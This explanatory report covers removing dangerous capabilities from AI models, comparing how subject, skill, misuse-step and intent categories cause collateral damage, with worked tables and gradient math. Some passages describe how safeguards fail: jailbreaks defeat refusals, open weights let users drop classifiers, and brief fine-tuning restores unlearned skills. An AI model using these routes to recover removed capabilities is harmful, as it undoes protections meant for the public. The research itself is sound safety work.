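# How the Choice of Category Affects What Is Lost When a Capability Is Removed from an AI Model

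## What capability removal is and how it harms what should survive

Capability removal means trying to make an AI model lack one ability, or knowledge of one subject, without changing anything else it can do. Most of the work concerns large language models, programs that learn to predict the next piece of text from a large body of writing and, in doing so, gain a working knowledge of the subjects it covers. Some of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people can use it to help or to harm. *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gives the two standard examples. Virology can help a researcher create a vaccine or help someone else design a pathogen, and knowledge of cybersecurity can be used to patch a flaw or exploit it.

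Biology shows why a developer would want to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and why it is hard to remove cleanly. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that aimed to make a virus spread more easily and evade the immune system (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*). But biologists routinely write grant applications, and legitimate medical research can closely resemble dangerous work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril came out of work on toxic components of snake venom. Deleting all of a model's biology knowledge would solve the problem, but it would also remove most of the reasons a doctor would use the model.

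Attackers and defenders in cybersecurity often need the same skill. For example, both have to find a flaw in a program, whether to exploit it or to fix it. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, users of this 2026 model can have it search source code for flaws, but safeguards block it from writing exploits, the programs that turn a flaw into an attack. Anthropic also tried to weaken the skills themselves in an earlier model, Opus 4.7. The trade publication ITPro quoted the company as saying that it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cybersecurity capabilities during training.

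### From target to category

In this report, a capability is anything a model knows or can do, measured by its performance on some kind of task or text. The *target* is the knowledge or skill that the developer wants to remove. Software cannot sort documents by a target that exists only as an idea, such as "knowledge useful for making biological weapons", so someone has to turn it into a keyword list, a classifier, a rulebook or a set of sample papers. This working definition is the *category*, and it determines which documents, questions or requests count as the target.

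A category's *granularity* is how coarse or fine it is. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) study models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. They define nested categories, from all viruses to viruses that infect humans to a single type of influenza.

Many removal methods need both a *forget set*, which contains examples of what to remove, and a *retain set*, which contains examples of what to preserve. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, uses a collection of hazard-related papers as its forget set and Wikitext, a body of Wikipedia articles, as its retain set. Wikitext covers general knowledge well enough, but it is much less useful for preserving *adjacent knowledge*, the harmless knowledge or skill that lies close to the target, such as medicine when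 the target is in biology. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, argues that generic retain data protects trivia and everyday coding but leaves the harmless work nearest the hazard unprotected.

The papers in that forget set come from the WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) benchmark, a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) sorts knowledge into three levels: basic facts to preserve, expert-level material such as advanced virology, and the hazard itself, meaning actual weapons instructions. Publishing questions about the hazard would help attackers, so the benchmark tests the expert level, which is material that leads up to the hazard, is closely related to it or forms part of it. The theory is that a model without this material will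 also lack most of the hazardous knowledge. This is reasonable, but it means that a widely used definition of what to remove, though built by experts, consists by design of material near the target.

The notation in *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reflects the same gap. One pair of symbols stands for the ideal forget and retain data, which only an oracle could supply. The developer's actual training data is split into three sets: text that a classifier confidently labels as target, text that it confidently labels as harmless, and uncertain cases.

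### Four places to act

*Data filtering* acts at the earliest stage, by leaving documents about the target out of the model's training data. Most leading laboratories already do a basic version of it, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

A developer can also prepare a model for capability removal while training it. A model stores what it learns in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts slightly after each batch of text. In *gradient routing*, text on a chosen subject adjusts only one designated part of the weights, which the developer can delete afterwards.

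*Unlearning* removes a capability after training by changing the model's weights. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) says the system should then show no knowledge or behaviour from the examples it was meant to forget, and should perform as before on unrelated tasks. This goal does not cover related tasks, which are where the problems arise.

Finally, the developer can leave the knowledge in the model and restrict its answers. *Refusal training* teaches the model to decline certain requests. A *safety classifier* is a separate system that screens requests or answers and can block them.

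### Removing knowledge and suppressing answers

Filtering, gradient routing and unlearning target a model's knowledge, while refusal training and safety classifiers suppress only its answers. Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 is a clear example of suppression. Both are the same underlying model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), but Fable 5 has different safeguards, which pass riskier requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Fable 5 therefore still has the same knowledge of virology as Mythos 5.

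*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes refusals and classifiers as layers on top of knowledge that the model still has. Users can get past these layers with a jailbreak, a prompt written to defeat the safeguards. If the developer publishes the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave the classifier out.

Suppression has the advantage, though, that it can depend on context. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about how antibodies recognise viruses, which a vaccine researcher and an attacker might word identically. A model without the knowledge can't help either of them. A model with refusal training can respond to what the conversation suggests about the person asking, but Wybitul adds that this person supplies all the evidence and can make it up.

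Researchers disagree about whether unlearning counts as removal or suppression. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) uses "removal" for training a new model without the data, or for methods that come provably close to that. It classes most unlearning of generative models as suppression, even though unlearning alters the weights, because the data has already shaped those weights and the later changes only make some outputs less likely.

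One practical test is to fine-tune the model (train it a little further) on a small amount of target text and see how fast the ability returns. When Roland and colleagues did this, the ability returned almost completely in models treated with the unlearning method they had tried, while models trained on filtered data resisted relearning it. The label "suppression" seems right for a method that fails this badly, but it is less clear that it fits every method that edits weights.

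A model may still produce a dangerous answer even after the capability is genuinely removed. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that models trained on filtered data could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt.

### Three ways a category goes wrong

Whichever method the developer picks, a category can fail by containing harmless material (over-inclusion), by lying so close to harmless material that the removal damages it (spillover), or by not covering the whole target (leftover knowledge). This report uses these names to organise the evidence, as the field has no agreed set. Bogen and colleagues use the closest terms, describing targets as over-inclusive or under-inclusive and treating the unintended loss of other information as a further problem.

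*Over-inclusion* is the loss of harmless material because the category itself contains it. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a developer who tries to stop a model from drawing Spiderman by removing everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue. Over-inclusion can also be deliberate. Li and colleagues included research on viral vectors, viruses that carry genes into cells, in WMDP. They acknowledged its large benefits for gene therapy but judged that wide public access to it offered little value and some danger. Sorting errors count as over-inclusion too. If a classifier files an article on yoghurt cultures under virology, the article is in practice part of the category, even if the written definition excludes it.

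*Spillover* is harmless material outside the category that is lost because the model processes it much like the material inside. Ronchetti calls this "concept bleeding" and describes how it happens in unlearning. Harmful and harmless tasks in a dual-use field share vocabulary, the network's early and middle layers handle them in much the same way, and single neurons serve several concepts at once. A change to the weights that targets one task therefore also shifts the other. *Entanglement* is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share a model's internals, and researchers can try to estimate it before they remove anything.

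Spillover can also occur without weight editing. A model trained on filtered data may be worse at immunology because the filter removed virology that would have helped. A model with refusal training may decline a question about household bleach because the wording resembles requests it was trained to decline.

*Leftover knowledge* is target knowledge that survives because the category missed it or the removal was incomplete. In the simple case, a document slips past a filter. Barez and colleagues describe a harder case. Because a capability comes from many pieces of knowledge working together, a model can lose every fact targeted for removal and still rebuild the skill from harmless pieces that remain. Similarly, Anthropic deliberately avoided training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but the model still became much better at them as its general ability grew. A finer list of tasks to avoid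 seems unlikely to have prevented that.

Over-inclusion and spillover together make up *collateral damage*, which is all the harmless capability lost in the removal. Leftover knowledge is the opposite failure and has to be counted separately.

### An example with invented numbers

In a made-up example, a model can answer 100 biology questions, and a developer wants to remove its ability to answer five of them. Another 15 are closely related to those five, and the other 80 are only distantly related, such as how plants make sugar from sunlight. The developer tries three categories of different breadth, using a method that removes everything the category covers.

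| Category | Questions covered | Lost by over-inclusion | Lost by spillover | Collateral damage | Target questions left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad: all of biology | 100 | 95 | 0 | 95 | 0 |
| Middle: the target and everything close to it | 20 | 15 | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| Narrow: the target as best the developer can list it | 4 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 1 |

Removing the broad category removes the five target questions and 95 harmless ones. Its measured spillover is zero only because no biology questions remain outside it, and any spillover would be in chemistry or medicine, which this test does not cover. The middle category covers the five target questions and their 15 neighbours, but removing it also removes four of the remote questions because the model handled them in a similar way. With the narrow category, the developer lists four of the five target questions, misses the fifth, and unintentionally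 damages six of the 15 close questions.

The narrow category does the least collateral damage. It removes 1.5 harmless questions for each target question, against 3.8 for the middle category and 19 for the broad one. But a fifth of the target remains, and if that includes the question an attacker needs, the reduction in damage was not worth it. Most of the middle category's damage is over-inclusion, which a developer can predict from the category's definition. All of the narrow category's damage is spillover, which a developer would find only by testing the close questions, since the remote 80 show no damage.

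The narrow category's advantage also depends on the invented figure of six. If the target and its neighbours were so entangled that removing four target questions also ruined all 15 close questions and four remote ones, the narrow category would lose 19 harmless questions, exactly as many as the middle one, and would still leave a target question behind. With no entanglement, it would lose none. Finding out which case is closer to the truth for a real model and a real hazard requires experiments that test whether a finer category reduces the damage or exchanges one kind for another.

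## Choosing what to remove: a subject, a skill or a step toward misuse

A developer who wants to remove a capability must first choose what kind of category to remove, then how narrow to make it. The category can be a subject, such as virology; a skill, such as finding flaws in software; or a step toward misuse, which covers whatever an attacker needs at one stage of an attack. It can also be defined by the intent of the person asking. Removing a subject and removing a skill can damage very different kinds of harmless work, even when the two categories are the same size.

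We can compare these bases using two harmless requests that a model should still be able to answer after a well-chosen category is removed. In the first, a vaccine researcher asks which harmless virus would be suitable for carrying one protein from a dangerous virus in a vaccine. In the second, a programmer pastes in code from her company's website and asks whether it contains a security flaw.

### Subject

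Subjects are the easiest categories to use because other people have already done most of the sorting. On Wikipedia, groups of volunteer editors called WikiProjects tag the articles relevant to their field, and a public table converts the tags into 64 topics, such as "Mathematics" and "Biography". *Language-agnostic Topic Classification for Wikipedia* (Johnson, Gerlach and Sáez-Trumper, 2021) reports that these topics covered 96% of English Wikipedia articles in December 2020. The paper also describes a small classifier trained to label articles in any language using only their links. Experienced editors checked a sample of its English labels and judged 89.5% of them correct.

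A subject category takes little effort to use, and anyone can look up why an article was placed in it. It also covers dangerous facts that the developer didn't think to list. But the 64 topics exist to help editors and researchers navigate an encyclopedia, and their boundaries have nothing to do with harm. Their sizes also vary widely, from about 10,000 English articles on libraries and information to almost 1.9 million biographies. Johnson and colleagues concede that some topics are too broad for certain uses.

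Articles also span subjects, averaging 2.5 topics each. When Shilov and colleagues used this scheme to remove biology from a model, they kept only the highest-scoring topic for each article, so an article on a viral disease had to count as either biology or medicine. How much help the vaccine researcher lost would depend on many such close decisions, but she would probably lose some either way, because her question requires a good deal of virology. Removing biology would not affect the programmer. But a model developer worried about cyberattacks would have to remove a subject that contains software security, such as computing, and the programmer would then lose most other help with code too.

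A subject works better as a category for removal when it overlaps little with everything else the model knows. Li and colleagues, who built the WMDP benchmark of hazardous knowledge, also released three practice exercises in removing ordinary subjects. They chose economics, law and physics partly because these are relatively separate from the other subjects in the exam they used. Developers who need to remove hazardous knowledge can't choose subjects for how separate they are.

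### Skill

Harm comes from what a model can do, so a skill may seem a more natural target than a subject. A skill category can also cover many subjects. Someone who wants a model to stop translating, for example, wants it to stop translating both recipes and contracts. But if the category is "finding flaws in software", it clearly includes the programmer's request. The vaccine researcher would probably be unaffected, because her question depends more on a body of knowledge than on any one skill a developer would think to list.

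Skills are also harder to specify. A developer can specify virology for a removal method by collecting documents about it, but specifying translation requires tasks with right and wrong answers. Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, did this for 24 language tasks, from arithmetic to dialogue. They had a Claude model write 200 to 400 examples of each task, discarded the bad ones by hand, and then tried to remove the ability to do each task, one at a time, from a Llama model with one billion parameters.

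Their method freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of additional ones on top. For each example, training reduces the quantity

log p(correct answer) − log p(wrong answer),

where p is the probability that the model gives to an answer. In a translation example, the gap between "bonjour" and "adios" as the French for "hello" should shrink until the model can't tell which is right. Three penalties limit the damage. Two of them keep the additional weights small and mostly at zero, and the third keeps those weights from doing much when the model reads ordinary text. The additions are also very simple in form. In mathematical terms they have rank 2, so each can change a layer's output along only two directions.

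Averaged over the 24 tasks, accuracy on the task targeted for removal fell from 67.5% to 41.6%. Accuracy on a general test with about 50 questions from each task fell only from 49.7% to 47.2%. The results differed greatly between tasks, as a selection of them shows. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better.

| Task removed | Accuracy on that task | Perplexity (11.12 before) | General test (49.7% before) |
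|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical computation | 100% → 0% | 11.11 | 51.6% |
| Moral reasoning | 94.4% → 19.4% | 11.21 | 48.0% |
| Translation | 82.5% → 57.5% | 11.05 | 51.3% |
| Common sense reasoning | 94.9% → 56.4% | 12.42 | 37.9% |
| Dialogue | 82.5% → 0% | 13.56 | 41.3% |
| Reading comprehension | 62.1% → 24.1% | 17.18 | 42.6% |
| Memory and context | 75.0% → 41.7% | 18.01 | 42.2% |
| Language generation | 100% → 77.8% | 50.60 | 41.5% |

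Removing arithmetic, moral reasoning or translation did almost no measured harm to the model's other abilities. Language generation had the worst result, because the model kept most of the skill and still became far worse at predicting text. Fu and colleagues suggest that broad generation tasks are harder to isolate because they use parts of the model that many other tasks share. This is plausible, but they did not test it. The general test had about 1,200 questions, so a change of one or two points in the table could easily be chance.

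A more serious doubt is whether the skills are gone. Accuracy here is the share of examples in which the model gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one, so a model that knew nothing would score about 50%. A score of 0% on arithmetic may mean that the model has learned to prefer wrong answers, which requires some ability to recognise right ones. The training formula allows this because its value keeps falling after the two probabilities become equal. Another task tests whether the model can work out which person in a sentence receives an object, and in some of the published examples the edited model does prefer the wrong name. The score on the general test also rose slightly after arithmetic was supposedly removed, although that test includes arithmetic questions. The experiment is good evidence that a developer can selectively disrupt some skills, but weaker evidence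 that the developer can delete them.

Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that matter for a skill. Attention heads are small units that pass information between positions in a text, and a language model contains hundreds or thousands of them. The researchers switched off random groups of heads, measured how the model's score changed, and identified the responsible heads with a regression that assumes only a few matter. About 100 trials were enough in a model with 1,024 heads, compared with 5,120 for testing heads one by one and picking the best five in turn.

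Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, disabling the top five heads had these effects, in percentage points:

| Skill | Loss on the skill | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems | 23 to 61 | 0.2 to 1.3 |
| Writing code | 7 to 49 | 0.7 to 3.7 |
| Swearing | 22 to 80 | 0.1 to 1.5 |
| Rhyming | 17 to 33 | 0.5 to 3.6 |

The heads seem to support the skill in general, not just performance on one test. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, disabling heads that the researchers had identified using word problems also cut the score on plain arithmetic by 60 points. But the general score averages four broad benchmarks, so it would barely change if the removal damaged a skill closely related to maths or coding. A skill also needs much more than its task-specific heads, since the model performed badly when the researchers kept those and disabled most of the others.

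Some heads contribute to almost every task. Disabling just one of these "universal heads" in the same Llama model lowered scores by 81 points in maths, 63 in code and 38 on the general tests, and the model began repeating itself. Bair and colleagues excluded such heads from their lists of task-specific ones. A developer who wants to remove one skill would also have to leave these heads in place, even though the skill depends on them.

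### What a list of skills leaves out

A flat list of tasks cannot show which tasks depend on the same abilities. "Finding software flaws" and "fixing a program that crashes" might be separate entries on a developer's list, but both require a model to keep track of earlier lines of code and work out what the program will do next. Weakening those abilities to remove flaw-finding also harms bug-fixing, but if the developer leaves them alone, the model keeps most of what it needs to find flaws.

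In *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities*, Fang, Wo and colleagues (2026) propose a taxonomy of 91 subskills in 14 domains that takes into account how capabilities depend on one another. The domains are arranged in three layers. The bottom layer contains perception, attention and memory. The middle layer contains language, reasoning, emotion and the ability to infer what others think. The top layer contains abilities that coordinate several simpler ones, such as planning, creativity and moral reasoning. Capability A supports capability B if B typically draws on A's representations or operations. It isn't enough for the two to appear in the same tasks. Memory supports language, for example, because understanding a long text requires remembering what came earlier.

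If models were organised like this, removing something near the bottom would damage whatever depends on it, while removing something near the top would leave its components intact. Fu and colleagues' results partly fit this pattern. Removing "memory and context" lowered the score on the general test by 7.5 points and raised perplexity by more than half. Removing moral reasoning lowered the score on its own test by 75 points and the general score by 1.7. They also found that the edits used to remove related tasks resembled each other, which suggests that those tasks share some of the model's internals.

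But the taxonomy's layers come from research on human development and psychology, and Fang and colleagues have not checked whether capabilities depend on each other in the same way inside a language model. They have some reason to doubt it, since models can do well on advanced reasoning problems and still make mistakes in counting. They also sorted 15,934 research papers by the capabilities studied, which shows what researchers study together but doesn't establish that one ability depends on another. The taxonomy is useful as a list of prerequisites to check before removing a skill, but it can't yet predict what damage the removal would do.

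### Step toward misuse

The WMDP benchmark is organized around the steps an attacker would take, rather than around subjects or general skills. Li and colleagues first wrote threat models describing how someone would carry out a biological, cyber or chemical attack, then wrote questions about what that person would need to know. In biology, the stages run from having an idea through design, building and testing to release. In cybersecurity, an attacker gathers information about a target, finds a flaw and prepares a way to use it, breaks in, and keeps control without being noticed. The benchmark has 3,668 questions, of which 1,273 are on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

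Choosing by step toward misuse lets a developer focus on the steps attackers find hardest. In a cyberattack, the hardest part is often finding a flaw and turning it into a weapon, which 1,242 of the cybersecurity questions cover, while only 20 cover gathering information. The developer can also keep knowledge that mainly helps defenders, such as laboratory safety rules, even though it belongs to the same subject as the knowledge being removed.

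Building the benchmark took a lot of expert work. It cost more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to release and used them as a check. One model scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so results on the public questions do seem to track results on the withheld ones.

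This basis could leave both harmless requests unanswered, although it has the most expert thought behind it. Viral vectors, the carrier viruses that the vaccine researcher is asking about, are one of the benchmark's six biology topics, with 228 questions. A request about a vaccine that doesn't use them might have fared better. Another 300 questions come under "Function Review", part of the stage in which attackers look for flaws. The programmer takes the same step as an attacker and differs only in what she does next. Both requests lie close to the hazard, so they are a hard test.

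Chemistry shows how much a category's purpose matters. Li and colleagues wrote chemistry questions to measure what models know, but ran their unlearning experiments only on biology and cybersecurity. They were unsure whether the safety gained by unlearning chemistry would justify the loss of general capability. They don't detail this tradeoff, but their list of topics suggests why it was hard to judge. The largest group, with 127 of the 408 questions, covers general knowledge of the materials and their properties. Attackers and chemistry students both need to know how dense or soluble a substance is. In other topics, questions within the same topic vary widely in how dangerous they are.

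The benefit of removal may also be smaller in chemistry. By their account, an attacker would struggle to buy the ingredients and to work outside a proper laboratory, and removing knowledge from a model changes neither problem. Testing a model on too broad a category makes the score harder to interpret but leaves the model's knowledge intact, while deleting the same category also removes ordinary chemistry.

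### Intent

Of the four bases, only intent would allow both requests, because the researcher and the programmer mean no harm. Intent is also the closest to what people object to, since hardly anyone minds a model finding a flaw in a program if its owner asks.

A model's weights contain no information about who will be asking. Suppose that a student on a security course and a criminal paste in the same code with the same question. The probability of an answer y, written p(y | x, θ), depends only on that text x and the weights θ, not on the person's intent. If a developer changes the weights to θ′, the new probabilities p(y | x, θ′) are still the same for both people, so an edit that makes the answer useless to the criminal also makes it useless to the student. Removing information therefore can't stop a model from helping criminals with attacks while letting it help students with hacking exercises,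 a limit that *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* accepts even though the post is broadly in favour of removal.

The criminal could mention the course just as the student could. A developer could also suppress the capability, without removing it, by training a model to answer only when the prompt contains a secret password, an idea that comes up in the discussion of *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*.

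Intent is more useful for deciding who gets access to which model. Li and colleagues propose giving ordinary users an unlearned model and approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, the original. The developer would then have to verify customers' identities and purposes, somewhat as banks do. Shilov and colleagues' removable module would suit this arrangement, because a single training run produces a model with the knowledge, and removing the module produces one without it. The developer would still have to decide which subjects, skills or steps toward misuse to remove from the second model.

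### The argument that dangerous capabilities cannot come out alone

Some critics think that no choice of category will solve the problem. Their argument has four premises:

1. Nearly every dangerous capability is dual-use, as finding software flaws is.
2. A model can rebuild what a developer removes. If facts A and B together imply C, a model that knows A and B and can reason will be able to work out C. There is little point in deleting a train's arrival time from a model that knows when the train leaves and how long the journey takes.
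3. A, B and the ability to reason are harmless and valuable, so the developer will want to keep all of them.
4. It is hard to train a model that reasons normally except when it would combine A with B. Neural networks tend to learn simple rules. An exception this specific will probably be shallow enough for users to get round, or else it will spread and damage other reasoning.

If all four premises hold, a developer who tries to remove a dangerous capability must either give up useful ones with it or leave the model able to rebuild it. The argument is strongest for general skills. It does not depend on any flaw in current methods, so better tools for editing weights would not refute it.

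The usual reply is that much of this is true, but some facts don't follow from anything else. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* gives biology, and virology in particular, as a field in which information is very hard to rediscover from scratch. Many of its facts come from experiments, and a model can't easily deduce the result of an experiment it hasn't read about. Specialist know-how, such as what to try when a laboratory procedure fails, is also hard to deduce. The post treats known types of software vulnerability differently, because a model with enough time to think could probably rediscover them.

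This reply is limited because a model can still use information that someone supplies in the prompt, a weakness Shilov and colleagues expect in their method too. A more capable model will also be able to rediscover more of what was removed, so a category that is safe to rely on today may not remain safe.

### Evidence on the premises

There is good evidence that dangerous capabilities are dual-use, but some are more so than others. Li and colleagues could often choose topics that are mainly useful for attack, and unlearning them damaged the model's knowledge of introductory virology much more than its knowledge of college biology. The loss was real, but it was concentrated in subjects close to the ones removed. Even if somebody needs each piece of dangerous knowledge, a developer still has to weigh how many people need it and how badly.

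The best evidence on rebuilding concerns a skill, cybersecurity, at which Opus 5 improved without training on it. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* reports a more direct experiment on facts. The researchers tried to make models unlearn sets of facts unrelated to each other, such as the birth years of invented people, then retrained the models on some of the facts and tested them on the rest. None of the three unlearning methods came close to halving the score on the facts held back from retraining.

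This result is a problem for unlearning, but it doesn't support the claim about rebuilding. Nobody can deduce one invented person's birth year from another's, so the models must have kept the answers in their weights throughout. The methods failed even on facts that are about as separable as facts can be, and the experiment doesn't show whether a better method could remove them. One way to avoid the problem is to filter the training data, because a model that has never read a fact has nothing to recover.

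The failed methods fit the premise that narrow exceptions will be shallow. The experiments on skills are less clear. Disabling five heads removed much of a model's maths ability with little harm to its general performance, which suggests that some skills are less connected to other abilities than the critics assume. But maths is a broad skill with its own typical problems. Nobody in these studies tried to remove one use of maths and keep another, which would be closer to what the critics argue is hard.

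Specialist knowledge may not be the easiest kind of capability to remove, since Bair and colleagues found it harder than skills to separate from the rest of the model. When they looked for attention heads responsible for the hazardous knowledge in WMDP, they found only weak signs of them in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and no choice of heads reduced the score by much. In two smaller models, disabling one or two heads had a large effect but also ruined scores on a general exam in the same multiple-choice format, so those heads apparently handled that kind of question rather than the hazardous content. This result may have more to do with attention heads than with knowledge, since earlier research traced individual facts to other parts of the network.

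Whether a capability can be removed on its own seems to depend on how easily the model could work it out again and how many harmless users need it. Finding flaws in ordinary code is a poor candidate for removal because a capable model can rebuild the skill from general programming knowledge and almost every programmer benefits from it. Controlling access to it makes more sense. Unpublicised details of how to handle a dangerous virus are a much better candidate. The vaccine researcher's question falls between these cases. A model that had never learned about carrier viruses would struggle to work out the answer, so removal would probably be effective, but she would be among the harmless users who lost the model's help.

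## Estimating how closely the target and its neighbours are tied

If a model handles the target and its neighbours in much the same way, removing a narrow category may do no less damage than removing a broad one. Before removing anything, a developer can estimate how closely the target and its neighbours are tied, using the trained model, a sample of target texts and a sample of harmless texts on neighbouring subjects. The estimate can be based on how similarly the model represents the two samples, or on how much a change aimed at one would affect the other.

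### Comparing activations

As a language model reads a text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. Averaging the last layer's activations over the whole text gives a single point in a space with a thousand or more dimensions. Texts on the target subject form one cloud of points, and texts on a neighbouring subject form another. If the clouds overlap a lot, the two subjects probably share much of the model's internals.

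Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues (2024), in *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, proposed a score for this overlap based on variance. Write t for the centre (average position) of the target cloud, n for the centre of the neighbouring cloud, and m for the centre of all the points together. The entanglement score is

(spread of target + spread of neighbours) / ½(|t − m|² + |n − m|²),

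where a cloud's spread is the average squared distance of its points from its own centre. Tight clouds that are far apart score low, and loose clouds with nearby centres score high. Suppose that each text had only one coordinate, and that two equally large clouds each had a spread of 1. With centres 4 apart, the score would be 2/4 = 0.5. With centres 1 apart, it would be 2/0.25 = 8.

Because the score uses only centres and spreads, it can mislead when a category has several parts. If the target consists of two topics on opposite sides of the neighbouring cloud, the centres can coincide and make the score infinite, even though no target text is near a neighbour. A broad category can also score higher than a narrow one only because its texts vary more. The score also depends on sample sizes, and for the same two clouds it halves as the target's share of the texts shrinks from half to almost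 nothing.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance that compares texts pair by pair instead. It needs a measure of similarity, commonly k(a, b) = exp(−|a − b|²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Then

MMD² = average k within the target + average k within the neighbours − 2 × average k between the two.

If both clouds have the same distribution, texts are as similar to the other cloud as to their own, and the distance is zero. A target with two separate topics is no longer a problem. But the result depends on σ, which sets how close two points must be to count as similar. MMD also averages over all pairs, so a few neighbouring texts in the middle of the target cloud barely affect it. Those few might be the vaccine research that the developer most wants to keep, so measuring each neighbouring subject separately is safer than pooling them.

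Unlearning changes a model's weights, but neither measure identifies which weights produce the activations. Two subjects could have activations that are far apart in the last layer even if mostly the same weights produce them.

### How forgetting one subject damages another

A model's loss on a text measures how badly it predicts that text. The gradient of the loss is the direction in which to change the weights to make the loss rise fastest. Call the target's gradient g and a neighbour's gradient h. The simplest way to unlearn the target is to take a small step of size s along g, which has these approximate effects:

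- change in the target's loss ≈ s(g · g)
- change in the neighbour's loss ≈ s(g · h)

The dot product g · h multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. If both gradients have length 1, then g · g = 1 and g · h = c, the cosine of the angle between them. Each unit of forgetting on the target therefore causes c units of damage to the neighbour. At c = 0 the neighbour is unaffected, at c = 1 it is damaged as much as the target, and at negative values it improves. If the gradients differ in length, the damage per unit of forgetting is c|h|/|g|, so a neighbour whose loss is steeper than the target's is damaged more than it would be if the lengths were equal.

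The developer can avoid this damage by removing the shared direction from the step and moving along v = g − ch instead. Since v · h = c − c = 0, the neighbour's loss stays the same. But v · g = 1 − c², so the step achieves only that fraction of the original forgetting. Because v is shorter than g, the developer can lengthen the step to its original size, which raises the fraction to √(1 − c²).

| Cosine c | Damage per unit of forgetting (plain step) | Forgetting left after removing the shared direction | Forgetting left if the step is then lengthened |
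|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 96% | 98% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 75% | 87% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 19% | 44% |

The last column is a hard limit in this approximation. *How Hard Can It Be?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no step of the same length can cause more forgetting without damaging the retained data. It also shows that, if the lengths of the gradients stay the same, the minimum damage for a given amount of forgetting never falls as the dot product rises.

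A real target has many neighbours. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that a step is safe for all the retained examples, to first order, only if it is at right angles to every one of their gradients. Weak ties can therefore add up. If the gradients of 20 neighbours each had a cosine of 0.2 with the target's and were at right angles to each other, removing all their directions from the step would leave 1 − 20 × 0.2², or 20%, of the forgetting. Protecting only the neighbours' average loss is easier, but the average can stay unchanged while immunology gets worse and botany improves.

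The dot product also matters for data filtering. Training on a neighbour's text moves the weights along −h, which changes the target's loss by about −s(g · h). If the cosine is positive, the model learns a little virology from each text on immunology, and vice versa. Filtering out the virology texts therefore removes their benefit to immunology, while the model still learns some virology from the immunology texts that remain.

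All of these results are first-order approximations, which treat the loss as linear over one step. Chen and colleagues estimated that the error for a single step is under 1% of the change, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and a limit on curvature from earlier work on standard datasets such as small images. But unlearning takes many steps, and the gradients change along the way. In their image experiments, the dot product grew as unlearning went on. One version of their method was supposed to improve performance on retained data at every step, but in a language model with 7 billion parameters it made performance slightly worse until they reduced the learning rate. Zhou and colleagues found that some damage can remain even after the shared direction is removed, up to a limit that grows with the square of the step size.

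A rise in loss also doesn't show which answers will change, so *Loss is Not Behavior* (2026) traces the interaction between forget and retain data through to the model's outputs.

Measurements on real models broadly fit the theory. Chen and colleagues compared two retain sets for the language model and found that the average dot product was about 50% higher (0.00061 against 0.00040) for the set that included paraphrases of the text to forget. These are raw dot products, so they can't be read as values of c. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) reports a negative cosine between the gradients of the forgetting and retaining objectives for every unlearning method it compares, which means that the two objectives conflict. *Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) considers whether closely aligned gradients would leave too little of the step, and reports that alignment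 was not high for most of the unlearning process in an image classifier.

### Testing whether entanglement causes the damage

Zhao and colleagues ran an early test in 2024, on image classifiers instead of language models. They ranked the training images by how far each image's activations in the model were from the centre of the whole dataset. They then took sets of 3,000 images to forget from different parts of this ranking, with low, medium and high entanglement. The entanglement scores were about 310, 1,077 and 1,612 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, and 964, 2,831 and 3,877 on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes. The low score on CIFAR-100 was almost as high as the medium score on CIFAR-10, so there is no fixed number above which a target counts as entangled.

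The researchers judged each unlearned model by how closely its accuracy matched that of a model retrained without the forgotten images. Every method did worse when entanglement was high than when it was low. Methods that teach the model wrong labels for the forgotten images did especially badly, perhaps because the model also applied those labels to similar images it should have kept. But each level of entanglement used different images, which may have differed in other ways, such as how heavily the model had memorised them. That could have affected the results, because the researchers also found that heavily memorised images were harder for most methods to unlearn.

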